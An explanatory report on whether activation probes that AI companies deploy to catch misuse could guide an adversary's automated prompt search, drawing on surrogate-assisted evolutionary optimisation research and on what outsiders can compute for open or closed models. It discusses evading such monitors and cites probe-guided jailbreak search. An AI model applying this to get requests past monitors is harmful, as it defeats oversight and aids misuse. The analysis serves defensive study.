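# When activation probes built for safety monitoring can guide an adversary's search

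## What a probe measures and why it could serve as a surrogate

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and returns a score, such as the likelihood that a user wants help with a cyberattack. AI companies run probes as monitors, systems that watch a model's inputs, outputs or internal state and flag or block part of the traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models against cyber misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting mistakes and unauthorised actions so that an automatic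 safeguard or a person can step in.

A probe suits safety monitoring because it takes little compute to run and its score carries information about something that is otherwise slow or resource-intensive to establish. Engineers want the same two properties in a surrogate, a function that is quick to compute and replaces a more demanding test during an automated search. A probe that a company builds to catch misuse could therefore also help someone search for requests that lead to misuse. How serious this is depends on what the score tracks and who can compute it.

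### Activations and the linear probe

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations hold rich information about the model's computations but are "opaque to a human reader". The lists are also long. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what a model represents just before it answers, recorded 62 lists of 5,376 numbers each from Google's Gemma 4 31B, or about 333,000 numbers for a single token in one prompt.

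A probe boils such a list down to one number. The simplest kind, the linear probe, which Kramár and colleagues trace back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016, does so with a weighted sum:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives the total z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps to a score between 0 and 1. The monitor raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator.

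For example, a text might produce an activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), in a model whose probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding b gives 0.6, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe does not flag this text. A second text with h = (4, 1, −0.5) gives 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2 and a score of about 0.96, so the probe flags it.

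*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a linear probe as separating its two classes with a single hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space of possible activations. The score depends only on an activation's position along the direction w, so two texts that match there get the same score however else they differ. Neither b nor the sigmoid, which always rises with its input, changes which of two texts scores higher. This matters little for monitoring, but it matters a good deal for a search because a search depends mostly on telling which of two candidates is better.

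The weights come from labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about making biological weapons. Training adjusts w and b until the harmful examples tend to score near 1 and the harmless ones near 0, while the language model stays frozen. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) see a practical advantage in a linear probe's limited power. A large network that succeeded at the same task might have worked out the answer on its own, but when a weighted sum succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations.

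A real prompt has many tokens, and the probe has to combine their weighted sums. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage. If 10 harmful tokens have a weighted sum of 6 each and 990 harmless ones have −2 each, the average is −1.92, barely above the −2 it would be without the harmful tokens. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also tried a running average in which each new token counts for half, and took its highest value over the whole text. In tests by Kramár and colleagues on very long inputs, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks. One with a running average missed under 2%, but it flagged about 14% of harmless long inputs, compared with 0.5% for the plain average.

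### What the score follows

A probe's score measures how closely a model's activations resemble, along one direction, those from examples labelled harmful. It does not measure harm itself, and it is not a dependable probability. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that an interaction is high-stakes.

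Resemblance can still be informative. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise "high-stakes" exchanges, those that could lead to significant harm, and tested them on quite different material, including medical notes and real users' prompts. The probes did about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models, but less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

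*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a critique by Wang and others, who argue that probes for malicious inputs pick up superficial patterns and that simple counts of short word sequences do comparably well. The paper then compared probes with similar text features on a different task, predicting where a safety classifier departs from the policy of the company deploying it. The probes did better in all six comparisons, catching between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while the text features caught between 7% and 56%. Because the tasks differ, this result does not refute the critique, but it does make it hard to dismiss probes in general.

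In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) built monitors, more elaborate than a linear probe, to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run. Others used activations that the same model produced when it processed an altered version of the transcript, with new wording, new formatting or an extra instruction at the start. Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Anyone who can run similar text through the same model can therefore recover most of the signal.

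### Why the score costs so little

Most of the computation a probe depends on goes into producing the activations, which the model does anyway in order to answer. The probe adds only a small calculation on those activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later Anthropic design, also reuses the model's activations in this way. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a Reflection AI model that uses 23 billion of its parameters on each token. At two operations per active parameter, the usual rule of thumb, Beam performs about 46 billion operations per token. A linear probe on one of its 5,120-number activations would need about 10,000. The paper's probe is more complicated because it keeps information from earlier tokens, and it needs roughly 688,000 operations per token, about one part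 in 67,000 of the model's own work.

Monitors that consist of a second language model need far more computation than probes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening one Claude model with a smaller one adds about 25% to the computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes did better than language-model monitors with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and McKenzie and colleagues report that theirs needed about a millionth. These ratios don't measure how much a probe slows a working service. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on one of the chips already serving Beam, output at 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate chip cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

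### Standing in for a slower test

The vocabulary of surrogates comes from engineering design. *Large Language Model-Driven Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithm for Expensive Optimization* (2025) gives car crashworthiness as an example of a problem in which every evaluation requires a computationally intensive simulation or a physical experiment. Suppose an engineer wants to choose the thickness of a dozen body panels so that the cabin deforms as little as possible in a collision. The deformation is the true objective. No formula gives it, and a detailed simulation might take ten hours.

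One common approach is an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a population of candidate designs, keeps the best and repeats. It needs only a result for each design, so it suits problems whose inner workings are hidden. But it often needs many evaluations, as *Relation Reasoning with LLMs in Expensive Optimization* (2026) points out. With 100 designs per round and 50 rounds, the engineer must run 5,000 simulations, which would take nearly six years on one machine.

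The engineer can shorten the search with a surrogate, a quick formula fitted to simulations that have already run. In each round, the engineer uses the formula to score all 100 designs and simulates only the most promising, which is the standard arrangement in *Composite Indicator-Guided Infilling Sampling for Expensive Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025). If the engineer simulates five designs per round, the search needs 250 simulations and takes about 104 days, plus the time for the runs that supplied the formula's data.

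Whether those days are well spent depends on the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it follows the true objective. A surrogate can be close in the values it predicts or in how it ranks the candidates. Suppose three designs deform by 10, 13 and 17 centimetres, and less deformation is better. One surrogate predicts 14, 17 and 21, which is four centimetres too high each time but puts the designs in the right order. Another predicts 11, 14 and 12, which has a smaller average error but ranks the worst design second. The first is the better guide for a search that keeps the better candidates and discards the rest. The second could lead the search towards a false optimum, a design that is best only according to the surrogate.

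Defenders already build monitoring probes much as engineers build surrogates. To label their training data, Alfano and colleagues had a language model work through a fixed set of policy questions for each passage of a conversation, which took several calls per passage and is far too slow for live traffic. They then trained a probe on more than a million of these labels, and it now approximates the slow judgement at every token. In the engineer's terms, the careful labelling is the true objective and the probe is its surrogate.

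An adversary instead wants a request that actually yields harmful help. Checking a candidate request properly requires getting the model's full answer and judging it. A score that tends to rise and fall with the outcome could replace part of that checking. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) found that probe scores could replace a more resource-intensive evaluation in an automated prompt search on open-weight models, with comparable results.

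The parallel between the two uses is imperfect, though. The probe adds almost no computation for a company, which is running the model anyway. An outsider has to run the model on every candidate, and saves effort only relative to the test that the score replaces. A probe's accuracy as a monitor also doesn't automatically carry over to search. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations of ambiguous stakes from their test sets, so their figures measure how well a probe tells clear cases apart. Much of a search consists of comparing near-identical variants, whose real differences are so small that a modest error can reverse their order. A probe might therefore be a respectable monitor but a mediocre guide for a search. It is hard to see how a defender could create that gap by design, however, because making the score uninformative to everyone would also make it useless for monitoring.

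### Who can compute a score

All of this requires a score, which takes both a probe and matching activations. An outsider can get both for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. Anyone with a copy can read every activation, as *Before the Choice* did with Gemma, and can run a published probe or train a new one. McKenzie and colleagues worked with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and released their dataset and code. Withholding a finished probe for such a model means an outsider has to do some labelling and training, but they can still get a score.

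The user of a closed model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back, but never sees the activations. Even if w and b leaked, the user couldn't compute the probe's score without them. Activations from another model can't simply be substituted, because Lee and Kondor show that two models can give identical outputs while their internal coordinates differ. For example, suppose one model represents a text as (3, 0) and the other represents it as (0, 3). A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 3 on the first and −3 on the second. Internal coordinates can also change between successive versions of one model, which is why *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as bound to a specific checkpoint, or saved version. However, researchers can sometimes learn a translation between two models' activations.

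People can have very different kinds of access to the same probe. Someone who has both the probe and the model can score any number of texts in private, without the company that built the probe finding out. This kind of access matters most when a developer decides what to publish.

Someone who sees only the live score that the service displays or returns still gets a graded answer, but has to submit a real request for each one. The operator can record or limit those requests, or close the account.

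Most users would see at most whether the service blocked a request. If the threshold is 0.9, requests scoring 0.31 and 0.88 are both permitted, and the user cannot tell which came closer to being flagged. When several monitors work together, the user may not know which of them caused a block. The outside testers whose attacks Cunningham and colleagues used in their evaluation had even less information, because they were attacking other Claude models and neither knew about the probes nor had access to them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that their probes might hold up less well against people who attack them directly.

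## How an approximate objective misleads an evolutionary search

A score helps a searcher only if better scores lead to better results. Aerodynamic engineers faced this limit years before anyone trained a linear probe. They had replaced slow flow simulations with fitted models and run evolutionary searches on those models. Some of the searches converged on the wrong answer, and the engineers had to work out why.

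### Replacing the flow simulation

*A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) describes how turbine blade designers can trade accuracy for speed. A wind-tunnel test measures a blade's performance directly. Designers can instead simulate the flow by solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves, but a three-dimensional simulation can take over ten hours on a high-performance computer. If they neglect viscosity and heat conduction, they can use the simpler Euler equations, and under certain conditions they can treat the flow as two-dimensional.

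In the last step, engineers replace the physics with a surrogate, often a small neural network, fitted to blades whose performance they already know. They then treat the simulation as the true objective, even though it only approximates the wind tunnel.

The weak point is the data, which is scarce because each data point requires a simulation. The data also tends to come from earlier design projects, so it clusters around shapes that somebody already found promising.

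### Searches that end in the wrong place

*On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, 2000) examines how an evolutionary algorithm behaves on such a model. In a longer study, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found on two test functions that the search converges incorrectly if the model has false optima. A patent application, *Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), describes experiments of this kind in detail.

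One of Jin and Sendhoff's test functions was the Ackley function, a broad bowl covered in small dents, whose lowest value is 0 at the origin. Because this minimum is known, an experimenter can see at once when a search has gone wrong. They ran one evolutionary search on the two-variable function itself and trained a neural network on 600 of the points it had evaluated, to imitate a company whose only data come from past projects. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and a search that used only the network converged there. They attributed the false minimum to the poor distribution of the data. The Ackley function's true value at (1, −4) is about 8.8.

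The Rosenbrock function, which is much smoother, gave the same kind of result. A network trained on 150 points produced an approximation that was almost flat on one side, and the approximation's lowest point lay where the true values are very large.

Adding training data fixed the problem with two variables but not with 12. In the two-variable case, Jin and Sendhoff added 150 random points to each training set, after which the false minima disappeared and the search found a near-optimum for both functions. In the 12-variable case, they added 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones. The networks fitted their training data well, but both searches still converged incorrectly.

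A given number of points covers less of the search space when a problem has more variables. Splitting each variable's range in half divides a two-variable problem into 4 regions, so 150 random points average about 37 per region. With 12 variables there are 4,096 regions, and 450 points can reach at most 11% of them. A good fit to the available data is therefore weak evidence that the approximate objective is accurate in most of the places a search might go.

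### A false optimum worked out

A problem with one variable is enough to show the mechanism. Let the true objective be f(x) = x², which a search should make as small as possible. The answer is x = 0, where f is 0. Let the surrogate be

g(x) = x² − 12·exp(−(x−3)²)

The added term lowers the surrogate by 12 at x = 3 and by almost nothing further away. At x = 0, the two functions differ by only about 0.001.

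Setting the slope of g to zero gives 2x + 24(x−3)·exp(−(x−3)²) = 0, and the surrogate's lowest point is the solution near x = 2.76. At that point, g is about −3.7, but f is about 7.6. A search that reaches it has minimized the surrogate g but not the true objective f.

Suppose that one generation of the search contains four candidates:

| x | True value f(x) | Surrogate g(x) | True rank | Surrogate rank |
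|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.99 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | −3.10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 2.90 | 4 | 4 |

The surrogate orders four of the six pairs correctly. Both of its mistakes rank x = 2.5 above a better candidate, so a search that keeps only the top-ranked candidate keeps that one. The next generation will consist of variations on it, most of them inside the dent.

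The result also depends on where the search starts and how widely it explores. The function g has a low ridge at about x = 1.37, between the dent and the true minimum. A search that starts at x = 1 and takes tiny steps downhill will end up close to 0 without reaching the dent, while one that explores more widely will find it. A more thorough search can therefore do worse than a less thorough one when the surrogate has a false optimum.

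### Why repeating the evaluation does not help

Many objectives are noisy. For example, physical tests of the same blade on two days will give slightly different readings. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, distinguish noise from the problem of an approximate objective. The usual treatment for noise is to average repeated measurements, since averaging n of them divides the standard deviation of the error by √n.

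Suppose an engineer could measure f directly, but with random noise of standard deviation 4, and wanted to compare x = 0 with x = 2.76, where the true values of f differ by 7.6. One measurement of each would put them in the wrong order about 9% of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each would reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 1 and make a wrong order practically impossible.

The surrogate g also ranks x = 2.76 ahead of x = 0, and repeating the evaluations doesn't change the ranking because the surrogate's error at a given point is fixed once the model is built. Jin and Branke describe such error as deterministic and systematic, and conclude that the only way to deal with it is to use the true objective for some evaluations.

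A large population also offers some protection against noise, because it contains many similar candidates whose random errors tend to cancel out. It offers little protection against a surrogate's error, because similar candidates share that error and averaging over them doesn't remove it. For example, the surrogate is 9.3 too low at x = 2.5, 12 too low at x = 3, and 9.3 too low at x = 3.5.

Systematic error harms the search when it is consistently larger in some parts of the search space than in others. An error that is the same everywhere does no harm because, as *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) points out, shifting a function by a constant does not move its optimum.

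A linear probe with fixed weights behaves like g in this respect. It gives a text the same score every time, as long as the same model processes the text in the same way. If the probe underrates a text, running it again will not correct the mistake.

### Checking some of the candidates

Engineers call the remedy evolution control, a rule that decides which candidates get the true evaluation and which get only the surrogate's. The rule has to keep the search from converging on a false optimum without using up the time the surrogate was supposed to save.

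Under individual-based control, the search checks some candidates in every generation, chosen either at random or because the surrogate rates them best. In the table above, checking the two best-rated candidates means computing f at x = 2.5 and x = 0.5, which gives 6.25 and 0.25. The search keeps x = 0.5, and the dent no longer misleads it. Jin and Branke also list the option of checking the candidates whose surrogate estimates are least certain, for instance those furthest from any existing data, which improves the surrogate in those regions.

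Jin and Sendhoff tested individual-based control on the 12-variable Ackley function with 12 candidates per generation. When they picked candidates for true evaluation at random, the search did not converge properly unless it evaluated at least 9 of the 12. Picking the candidates that the network rated best worked much better, and retraining the network on the new results helped further. With retraining, 2 true evaluations per generation were enough for the search to report the correct value for its best candidate, but it had to evaluate about half of the population to find a good solution.

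Generation-based control checks every candidate in some generations and none in the others. It suits engineers who can run many simulations in parallel. Jin and Sendhoff advise checking more than half of the generations when the surrogate has a false global minimum. But a fixed schedule is wasteful because the surrogate may be accurate in one region and poor in the next. According to Jin's survey, a fixed schedule can also make the search oscillate strongly when the surrogate's errors are large.

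Adaptive control adjusts the schedule to the surrogate's recent record. In Jin and Sendhoff's version, the search compares predicted and true values at the end of each cycle and sets the number of checked generations for the next one:

checked generations = minimum + whole part of [(recent error ÷ largest allowed error) × (maximum − minimum)]

If each cycle has six generations, of which at least 1 and at most 5 are checked, a recent error at 60% of the allowed limit gives 1 + 2 = 3 checked generations, and an error at 20% gives 1. The minimum stays above zero so that the search always has some fresh evidence about the surrogate. Recent errors are a reasonable guide because this kind of search mostly takes small steps, so the next candidates will lie close to the last ones.

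Jin and Sendhoff applied the method to a turbine blade, with one network predicting the pressure loss and another the angle at which the air leaves the blade. Over 185 generations the search called the flow simulation 874 times, enough for about 73 generations without surrogates, so they ran those 73 generations for comparison. The pressure loss was 0.110 with surrogates and 0.113 without, and the angles were almost identical. Since the search with surrogates had converged by about generation 120, they estimated that it saved over 30% of the computation time. That is useful when a simulation takes hours, but much less than one might expect from surrogates that take almost no time to run, mostly because the search kept calling the simulation to check them.

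Later methods needed far fewer checks. *Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a better aircraft wing section that started with 70 simulations and could run 84 more. Between checks, the search could try up to 10,000 shapes on the surrogates. It then simulated the shape with the best surrogate score and, in some rounds, the one for which the surrogates' predictions differed most. The best design from 20 runs improved the ratio of drag to lift by 35% over the original. So the rule of checking about half of the candidates applies to a small population and a poorly trained network, not to every search. The number of checks a search needs depends on how accurate the surrogate is and how well the search chooses what to check.

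### Searches that cannot check

All of these methods assume that the searcher can evaluate the true objective when needed. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, call such a search "online". An "offline" search has only a fixed set of old data, and they name false optima as its main technical weakness.

Offline searches are common in industry. Jin and colleagues describe one for furnaces that melt magnesium ore in ten-hour batches. The researchers had 60 records from five furnaces and could not run new trials during the search. Because they could not test the recommended settings, they tested the algorithm on benchmark problems with known answers. Good results there made the furnace settings credible, but Jin and colleagues say that offline methods in general produce solutions that are hard to validate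 before someone puts them into practice.

An approximate objective tends to mislead a search more as the search goes on. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* describes errors building up as a search moves away from its data. *Janus* (2026) gives an example from protein engineering. A surrogate model learned to predict how brightly variants of green fluorescent protein glow from variants close to the natural protein. An evolutionary search then optimised the prediction over a much wider range of variants. The predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9.

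Part of the reason is that a search selects for the surrogate's errors as well as for merit. Suppose that 100 designs are equally good and that the surrogate's error varies among them with a standard deviation of 1 unit. On average, the surrogate will overestimate the design with the best prediction by about 2.5 units. With 10,000 such designs, the overestimate grows to about 3.9 units because the search has more chances to find a large error, even though the individual predictions are no less accurate.

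*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) states that a surrogate must therefore be reliable on the solutions the search visits. These may not resemble the solutions it was tested on. The same condition applies to probes, whose published accuracy is usually measured on a fixed set of prompts that were not generated or modified by a search.

### When error helps

Error in an approximate objective can harm the search, but it occasionally helps. *Generalizing Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Computation* (Lim, Jin and colleagues, 2010) calls the harm the "curse of uncertainty" and the benefit the "bless of uncertainty". The benefit arises when the true objective has its own local optima where the search can get stuck.

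The function f(x) = x² + 10·(1 − cos 2πx) is the one-variable form of a test function named after Leonard Rastrigin. Its global minimum is at 0, but it also has a local minimum near each whole number close to 0. A search that starts at x = 3 and takes small steps on f stays there, at a value of about 9, because a ridge more than 26 high separates it from the next valley. If the same search uses the crude surrogate g(x) = x², which omits the cosine term, it moves down to 0, which happens to be the global minimum of f.

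Between −5 and 5, this helpful surrogate is wrong by 10 on average, while the harmful one with the dent at x = 3 is wrong by only about 2. Whether a surrogate misleads a search evidently depends on where its errors lie and in which direction, not on their average size.

Engineers sometimes use this effect on purpose, fitting a smooth model to remove local optima. Jin cautions that it is generally difficult to build a model that smooths a function without moving its global optimum. Jin and Branke also cite several studies in which a moderate amount of random noise got a search out of a local optimum.

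Han and colleagues may have found a benefit of this kind by accident. They took an established search method for problems with 1,000 variables and replaced its simple surrogate with TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tasks. TabPFNv2 had lower prediction error in all ten comparisons and ranked candidates better in nine, but the search got significantly worse results on all five test problems. On the one problem they examined more closely, the old surrogate gave wildly favourable predictions for candidates far from its data, while TabPFNv2's predictions stayed close to the average of its data. They suggest that the wild predictions encouraged exploration. If so, the search could tolerate them because it was online, and true evaluations would show which of the distant candidates were good. An offline search with the same surrogate would not have had that check.

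### What a probe's score leaves out

The surrogates described so far predict the quantity that the engineer wants to improve. A harmfulness probe, by contrast, scores one property of the text, while an attacker needs the service to let the request through, the model to answer instead of refusing, and the answer to be correct and useful for the intended purpose. That property relates differently to each of these requirements.

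Harmless text also scores low. A request for a bread recipe will pass almost any monitor, but it is useless to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. A search that only lowered the score could therefore drift towards harmless requests and appear to make excellent progress, much like the protein search in *Janus*.

A simple model shows the conflict between passing the monitor and keeping a request useful. Let h, between 0 and 1, be how much of the attacker's purpose a request retains. Suppose the monitor lets the request through with probability 1 − h, and a request that gets through serves the purpose with probability h. The overall chance of success is then h(1 − h), which peaks at 0.25 when h = 0.5. It is 0 at h = 0, where every request passes but none is useful, and at h = 1, where the monitor stops everything. A search that fully maximizes or minimizes a score that rises steadily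 with h will end at one of these two extremes and fail.

Real monitors can give different scores to two requests with the same purpose, and that difference may be exactly what an attacker is looking for. This limits the comparison with engineering. If the probe is itself the deployed monitor, its score determines whether a request is flagged, so it is not a surrogate for that outcome. A harmful request that scores low is an error from the defender's point of view, but the score can mislead the attacker only about the rest of the aim, not about the flag.

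How much protection this mismatch gives depends on how easily the attacker can assess what the approximate objective leaves out. An engineer has to simulate a blade to see that it is poor, but anyone can see that a request for a bread recipe no longer serves the attacker's purpose. Drift into plainly harmless text therefore stops only an unsupervised search. The mismatch is more of an obstacle when the request stays on subject but the answer is vague or wrong. The attacker then has to obtain the full answer and judge it, and someone without the relevant expertise may be unable to tell a correct technical answer from a plausible mistake. That person is in much the same position as the furnace researchers, who had a recommendation and no way to test it.

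In Jin and Sendhoff's experiment, checking 2 candidates in 12 against the true objective was enough to show how good the best candidate really was, but finding a good one required checking about half. Those numbers come from smooth functions of 12 variables and should not be applied to text. With text, too, a few checks would probably show an attacker that low scores are not producing useful answers, but finding useful answers would probably take more checks or a better guide. With an open-weight model, only the computing budget limits the number of checks, whereas a closed service that restricts repeated attempts would keep the attacker closer to an offline search.

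How much an approximate score misleads a search also depends on whether it serves as the objective or as a constraint. Han and colleagues compared surrogates that predict the objective with surrogates that predict only whether a candidate satisfies a constraint. Using TabPFNv2 in place of the objective made results significantly worse on seven of ten problems. Using it in place of the constraint made them worse on one, better on one and no different on eight. They reason that an objective directly steers the search, while a constraint mainly limits where it can go. Constraint surrogates can also do serious harm. In another of their tests, on a problem where TabPFNv2's predictions covered too narrow a range, the share of runs that found any permissible solution fell from 100% to 36%. The comparison suggests that a probe pulls the search towards harmless text most strongly when its score is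 the whole objective, and less strongly when it is one condition among several.

The prompt search by Collu and colleagues is also direct evidence against relying on the mismatch. It used probe scores in place of the slower evaluation, and the gap between the score and the aim was not wide enough to spoil the results. A defender can reasonably count the mismatch as an obstacle to someone who has a probe but cannot check or judge the answers. It offers much less protection against someone who can check and judge them, and the same is true of any false optimum that a defender might plant on purpose.

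## How accurate a surrogate must be: an experiment with adjustable error

In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) built an artificial surrogate whose error rate they could set, to isolate the effect of accuracy. Two real surrogates, such as a polynomial and a neural network fitted to the same data, differ in both how often and where they are wrong, and either difference could explain why one search did better.

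### The artificial surrogate

Given two candidates, the artificial surrogate computes the true objective for both, finds which is better, and then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 0.8, it reverses one answer in five. At 1.0 it is always right, and at 0.5 it is no better than chance. The true evaluations inside the surrogate do not count towards the search's budget.

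Hanawa and colleagues tested surrogate accuracies from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 on six functions from a 2015 competition of the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC 2015). Two have a single valley, two have many local optima, and two combine both features. They tested each function with 10 variables and with 30. Each search had a population of 40 and was limited to 2,000 true evaluations, and they averaged the results over 21 trials.

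They used the surrogate under three forms of evolution control:

- **Pre-selection.** The surrogate compares each new candidate with its parent. If it prefers the parent, the search discards the new candidate unchecked. Otherwise the search evaluates the new candidate and keeps it only if it really is better.
- **Individual-based control.** In each generation the search evaluates the 20 new candidates that the surrogate rates best. It then picks 40 survivors from parents and offspring, relying on the surrogate wherever a true value is missing.
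- **Generation-based control.** The search runs for 30 generations on the surrogate alone and then evaluates only the top-rated candidate.

These rules use up the evaluation budget at very different rates. With 30 variables, the starting sample takes 150 evaluations and leaves 1,850. That is enough for about 46 generations if the search evaluates all 40 new candidates in each one, about 92 under individual-based control, and 55,500 under generation-based control.

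### Results for the three strategies

With pre-selection, the average result improved with each increase in surrogate accuracy, on all six functions and with either number of variables, although the differences between neighbouring accuracy levels were not always significant. At an accuracy of 0.5, the search did about as well as a matching search without a surrogate.

Arithmetic accounts for this pattern. Suppose one new candidate in ten truly beats its parent. A surrogate with an accuracy of 0.5 passes half of the good candidates and half of the bad ones, so one in ten of the evaluated candidates is an improvement, the same as without a surrogate. At an accuracy of 0.7 the share rises to 21%, at 0.9 to 50%, and at 1.0 every evaluated candidate is an improvement. A surrogate's mistake can waste an evaluation or lose a good candidate, but it cannot put a worse candidate into the population.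 Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), who compared four control methods using real neural networks as surrogates, also found that pre-selection seemed the most stable.

Individual-based control gave similar results at any accuracy of about 0.7 or higher. In each generation, half of the new candidates receive a true value, and the search compares these with one another without error, so it depends less on the surrogate. On several functions, a search with a surrogate accuracy of 0.9 beat one with an accuracy of 1.0. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that occasional mistakes let inferior candidates survive and keep the population varied, which can help a search escape a local optimum.

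Generation-based control depended most on the surrogate being better than chance. At an accuracy of 0.5, with 30 variables, it finished behind the search without a surrogate on five of the six functions, though on three of those it led for the first 200 or 300 evaluations. When the surrogate ranks candidates at random, the population drifts for 30 generations between checks, and each check covers only one candidate. Results were significantly better at 0.6, and increasing accuracy beyond 0.8 made little difference on most functions.

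Hanawa and colleagues then repeated part of the comparison in accuracy steps of 0.01 to find where one strategy starts to outperform another. They recommend individual-based control for accuracies up to 0.56, generation-based control from 0.57 to 0.99, and pre-selection only for a perfect surrogate. These boundaries are simplified, because the results varied by function. Generation-based control was already better than individual-based control at 0.51 on one function, but only matched it on two others, at 0.53 and 0.57. On one of the composite functions, pre-selection beat generation-based control at most levels above 0.91.

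Pre-selection probably needs such high accuracy because improvements become rare late in a search. If only one new candidate in 100 is better than its parent, then even with a surrogate accuracy of 0.99, half of the true evaluations go to candidates that are no better.

### Why 0.57 was enough

When a surrogate has an accuracy of 0.57, a search does best by following it for 30 generations at a time, even though the surrogate is wrong in 43 comparisons out of 100. One reason is that a slight preference for better candidates adds up over many generations.

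The other reason is that the artificial surrogate draws a fresh random error for every comparison, even if it has compared the same two candidates before. If 101 independent comparisons each favour the better candidate with probability 0.57, the majority will favour it about 92% of the time. The search does not use majority votes, but it sorts the candidates that stay in the population again in each generation, which probably has a similar effect.

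A probe does not offer this benefit, because its score for an unchanged text is fixed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyses how to choose among generated answers using an imperfect verifier, also treats repeated checks of one answer as dependent on each other.

Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate is equally accurate everywhere, whereas a real surrogate's accuracy tends to improve as data accumulate and to vary from region to region. Errors that are spread evenly and drawn anew each time cannot create a false optimum, which Jin considers more harmful to a global search than lower accuracy. In this respect the experiment understates the harm that inaccurate surrogates can do.

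In another respect, the experiment is too harsh. At an accuracy of 0.8, the artificial surrogate is as likely to misrank two candidates that differ greatly as two that are nearly tied. A real surrogate that got one pair in five wrong would make most of its mistakes on near-ties, where choosing the wrong candidate matters little.

The test problems are also numerical functions, most of which change gradually when a variable changes a little, whereas a single word can reverse the meaning of a text. The results therefore don't establish 0.57 or 0.7 as the accuracy at which a probe becomes useful to an attacker. The finding most likely to carry over to probes is that a search can still work with a poor surrogate if it checks enough of the candidates it keeps.

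### Squared error and rank agreement

The artificial surrogate's accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Engineers more often judge a fitted model by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and true values. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, call this measure "ill-suited" to surrogate-assisted search because it poorly indicates whether the surrogate selects the right candidates. Many evolutionary algorithms use only the order of the candidates.

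In the earlier example of three car designs, the surrogate that was always four centimetres too high has a mean squared error of 16. The surrogate that ranked the worst design second has a mean squared error of 9, so the poorer guide scores better on this measure.

Kendall's tau, the usual measure of rank agreement, favours the better one:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

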